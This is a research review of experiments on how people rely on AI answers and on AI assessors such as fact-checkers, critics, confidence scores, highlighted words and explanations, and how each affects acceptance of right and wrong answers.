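Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, had 162 people check details that an AI had supposedly extracted from science news articles, such as where a study took place. On average, 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, another had three relevant passages, and the third had a language model's explanation. The researchers told the third group that a different AI would check each answer. The reported averages imply these results for every 100 answers:

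| | Full article: accepted | Full article: rejected | AI check: accepted | AI check: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 64 | 6 | 69 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | 8 | 22 | 18 | 12 |

People who saw the AI check rated their trust in the AI that wrote the answers at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for those who had the article. They accepted 5 more right answers and 10 more wrong ones than the article group. Their overall accuracy was lower (81% versus 86%), but not significantly so, while they caught significantly fewer errors. The group with three passages accepted 59 right answers and 6 wrong ones.

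Irons and colleagues made the check lenient by prompting the model to justify each answer. Even so, the model sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong. A stricter assessor might have helped more.

A person who accepts or rejects answers has a true and a false acceptance rate, just as an assessor does. Subtracting the second from the first gives an "acceptance gap", which is zero for someone who can't tell right answers from wrong ones. The gap was about 65 points with the article or the passages and 39 with the AI check. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some studies report only whether people and AI together make more accurate decisions than people alone. That can hide over-reliance. If 95% of the answers had been right and the acceptance rates had stayed the same, people with the AI check would have judged 95% of answers correctly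 and people with the article 90%, even though those with the AI check would still have accepted more than twice as many wrong answers.

### Confidence and highlighted words

People are poor at judging from the text alone whether an answer is right. In experiments for *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people estimated how likely a model's answers were to be correct. When the answers came with ordinary explanations, these estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal confidence had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions, so it contained useful information that the explanations didn't convey.

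In a second set of experiments, the answers expressed varying certainty, such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". The researchers then kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's confidence, to simulate a system in which the two always matched. People's estimates became better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones more accurately, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know the right one. A warning is therefore more useful to someone who can look the answer up or ask an expert.

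Showing people a confidence score instead of a phrase helps only if the score is accurate. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that current models are overconfident on average, and more so on hard tasks. An uncorrected score would therefore tend to mislead people most on hard questions, where they most need help.

Another approach is to highlight the words a model was unsure of. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested this with 400 people, who answered two questions from a law school admission test, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. Half the advice was wrong. The table covers cases where the advice differed from a person's first answer:

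| What people saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| Advice with highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| Advice with a general disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 |

Highlighting mostly made people more cautious about all advice. Its effect was statistically significant only for wrong advice. One reason it helped so little may be that it marked words with low token probabilities, which depend partly on wording.

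The disclaimer, which reminded people to verify the information, was the only version that significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice followed. It was identical on every answer, so it couldn't indicate which ones were wrong and presumably worked by making people think harder. An assessor's verdict ought to do better than a fixed reminder, but few trials compare the two. The result may not generalize, since it rests on two questions, and the disclaimer brought no significant improvement when people estimated the number of beans in a jar. Bo and colleagues also warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a warning they see constantly.

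### Fact-check labels and written critiques

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw no fact-checks, some saw checks by ChatGPT, and others saw checks written by people. ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two, but it called only 3 of the 20 true headlines true. It called 4 of them false and was unsure about 13.

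The researchers measured the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones, which is the acceptance gap applied to news. Human fact-checks widened it by 18 points, mainly because belief in true headlines rose by 16 points. Compulsory ChatGPT checks changed it by −4.5 points, which was not statistically significant. Two effects on particular headlines were significant:

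- Belief in true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by 12.8 points.
- Belief in false headlines that it was unsure about rose by 9.1 points.

ChatGPT was good at spotting false headlines, but it confirmed so few true ones that it gave people little reason to believe them. The model is old, and a current one with a search engine would probably confirm far more. Still, confirming true headlines was the part of fact-checking that helped most in this experiment, and an assessor that only catches errors doesn't do that.

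A written critique gives the reader specific faults to check. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise answers and gave its comments to contractors with a median of five years' Python experience who were reviewing code. With the critic's help, the contractors missed fewer serious problems than they did alone, but reported more invented or trivial bugs. They still reported fewer of these than the critic did by itself, because they often deleted its comments.

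The critic also examined ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, reviewers who saw its critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. When a second person rated "flawless" answers again without a critique, they substantially lowered the rating in 6%. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers only answers the critic had flagged. The main tests used code with known bugs, so they don't show how often a critique would lead someone to reject correct code.

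### How a verdict can mislead

If a system marks only the answers it doubts, people may assume that it has approved the rest. Trusting the unmarked answers would have worked well in the headline experiment, where 16 of the 18 headlines that ChatGPT didn't call false were true, but badly in TeamBench, where most of the work that the Verifiers accepted was faulty. Users would see no mark in either case. The rise in belief when ChatGPT was unsure suggests that people may even treat the lack of a verdict as mild approval. This evidence is indirect, because those headlines carried an explicit statement of uncertainty, and it comes from only two headlines. Interface designers could reduce the ambiguity by marking separately the answers that passed a check, those the assessor couldn't settle, and those it never examined.

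A false warning can make people distrust a correct answer, as happened when ChatGPT called true headlines false. False warnings also make up a larger share of all warnings as generators improve.

People may also stop checking when the assessor is usually right. Irons and colleagues cite earlier automation research showing that automating the search for information often helps people, while automating the decision makes them less likely to notice errors. In their experiment, people spent 25 seconds on each answer they judged correctly with the AI check, compared with 46 seconds with the full article. Some of that difference comes from having less to read, but people who rely on a recommendation also learn less about the case and are less likely to spot a mistake.

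### Reasons or evidence

One remedy is to show users why the assessor reached its verdict. Bhattacharjya and colleagues link assessors to explainers for this purpose. IBM Research later released EvalAssist, a tool that helps developers build and test language-model judges. According to an AI Alliance post, a study of practitioners and researchers found that users trusted models more when they could inspect the reasoning, and that letting users agree or disagree with it helped calibrate their trust. The post doesn't report how often users accepted correct and incorrect verdicts, so it is stronger evidence that explanations raise trust than that they help people trust the right verdicts.

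Two experiments measured those rates for answers with explanations. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave 125 people with a high school education science and mathematics problems that most of them couldn't solve. Half the AI's answers were wrong in both experiments:

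| Experiment | Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Nothing | 67% | 78% | −11 |
| | Explanation | 78% | 83% | −5 |
| | Links to sources | 73% | 68% | 5 |
| | Explanation and links | 80% | 77% | 3 |
| Palod and colleagues | Nothing | 60% | 54% | 6 |
| | Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 16 |
| | Model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 21 |
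| | Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 |

The negative gaps arose because the factual questions were chosen to be hard, and the wrong answers often looked more plausible than the right ones.

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations and reasoning traces persuade people without informing them. Their figures don't fully support this, because acceptance of right answers rose much more than acceptance of wrong ones. In 100 answers, half of them right, the one-sided argument would lead people to accept about 7 more right answers and 2 more wrong ones. That is worthwhile for trivia but perhaps not for drug doses. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so some of these differences could also be due to chance.

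People rated the one-sided explanation helpful 83% of the time and the two-sided explanation helpful 72% of the time, even though the two-sided explanation led them to accept fewer wrong answers.

Sources were the only addition in the factual experiment that clearly raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 people never opened a link. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves (70%) than when they were consistent (83%). An assessor that checks consistency could point out such contradictions to readers who would otherwise miss them.

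*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, is the most direct test of showing people an assessor's work. The team built a fact-checker that searches the web, selects quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict with a confidence score. They showed different parts of this output to separate groups of about 72 people, and focused on 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower.

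Search results with quotations raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences that the fact-checker had judged correctly. On sentences it had misjudged, accuracy was 64.0% with the search results and 61.5% without help, so the evidence did no measurable harm. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to 86% when the fact-checker was right but significantly lowered it when the fact-checker was wrong. Showing arguments for both sides neither helped nor hurt, which casts some doubt on the better result for two-sided arguments in the science problems.

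These results favour showing evidence before, or instead of, a verdict when the assessor is unsure. The researchers then let the fact-checker decide the cases where it was confident and had people decide the rest using its evidence. This combination was right on 91.3% of all sentences, compared with 87.7% for the fact-checker alone and 89.3% when the people worked without its evidence.

In a later round, the same pool of people had become better at fact-checking, and the evidence no longer improved their accuracy significantly. Seeing the full output with a confidence score made them less accurate than they were without help. A trial with new users can therefore overstate how much an assessor will help people who do the work every day.
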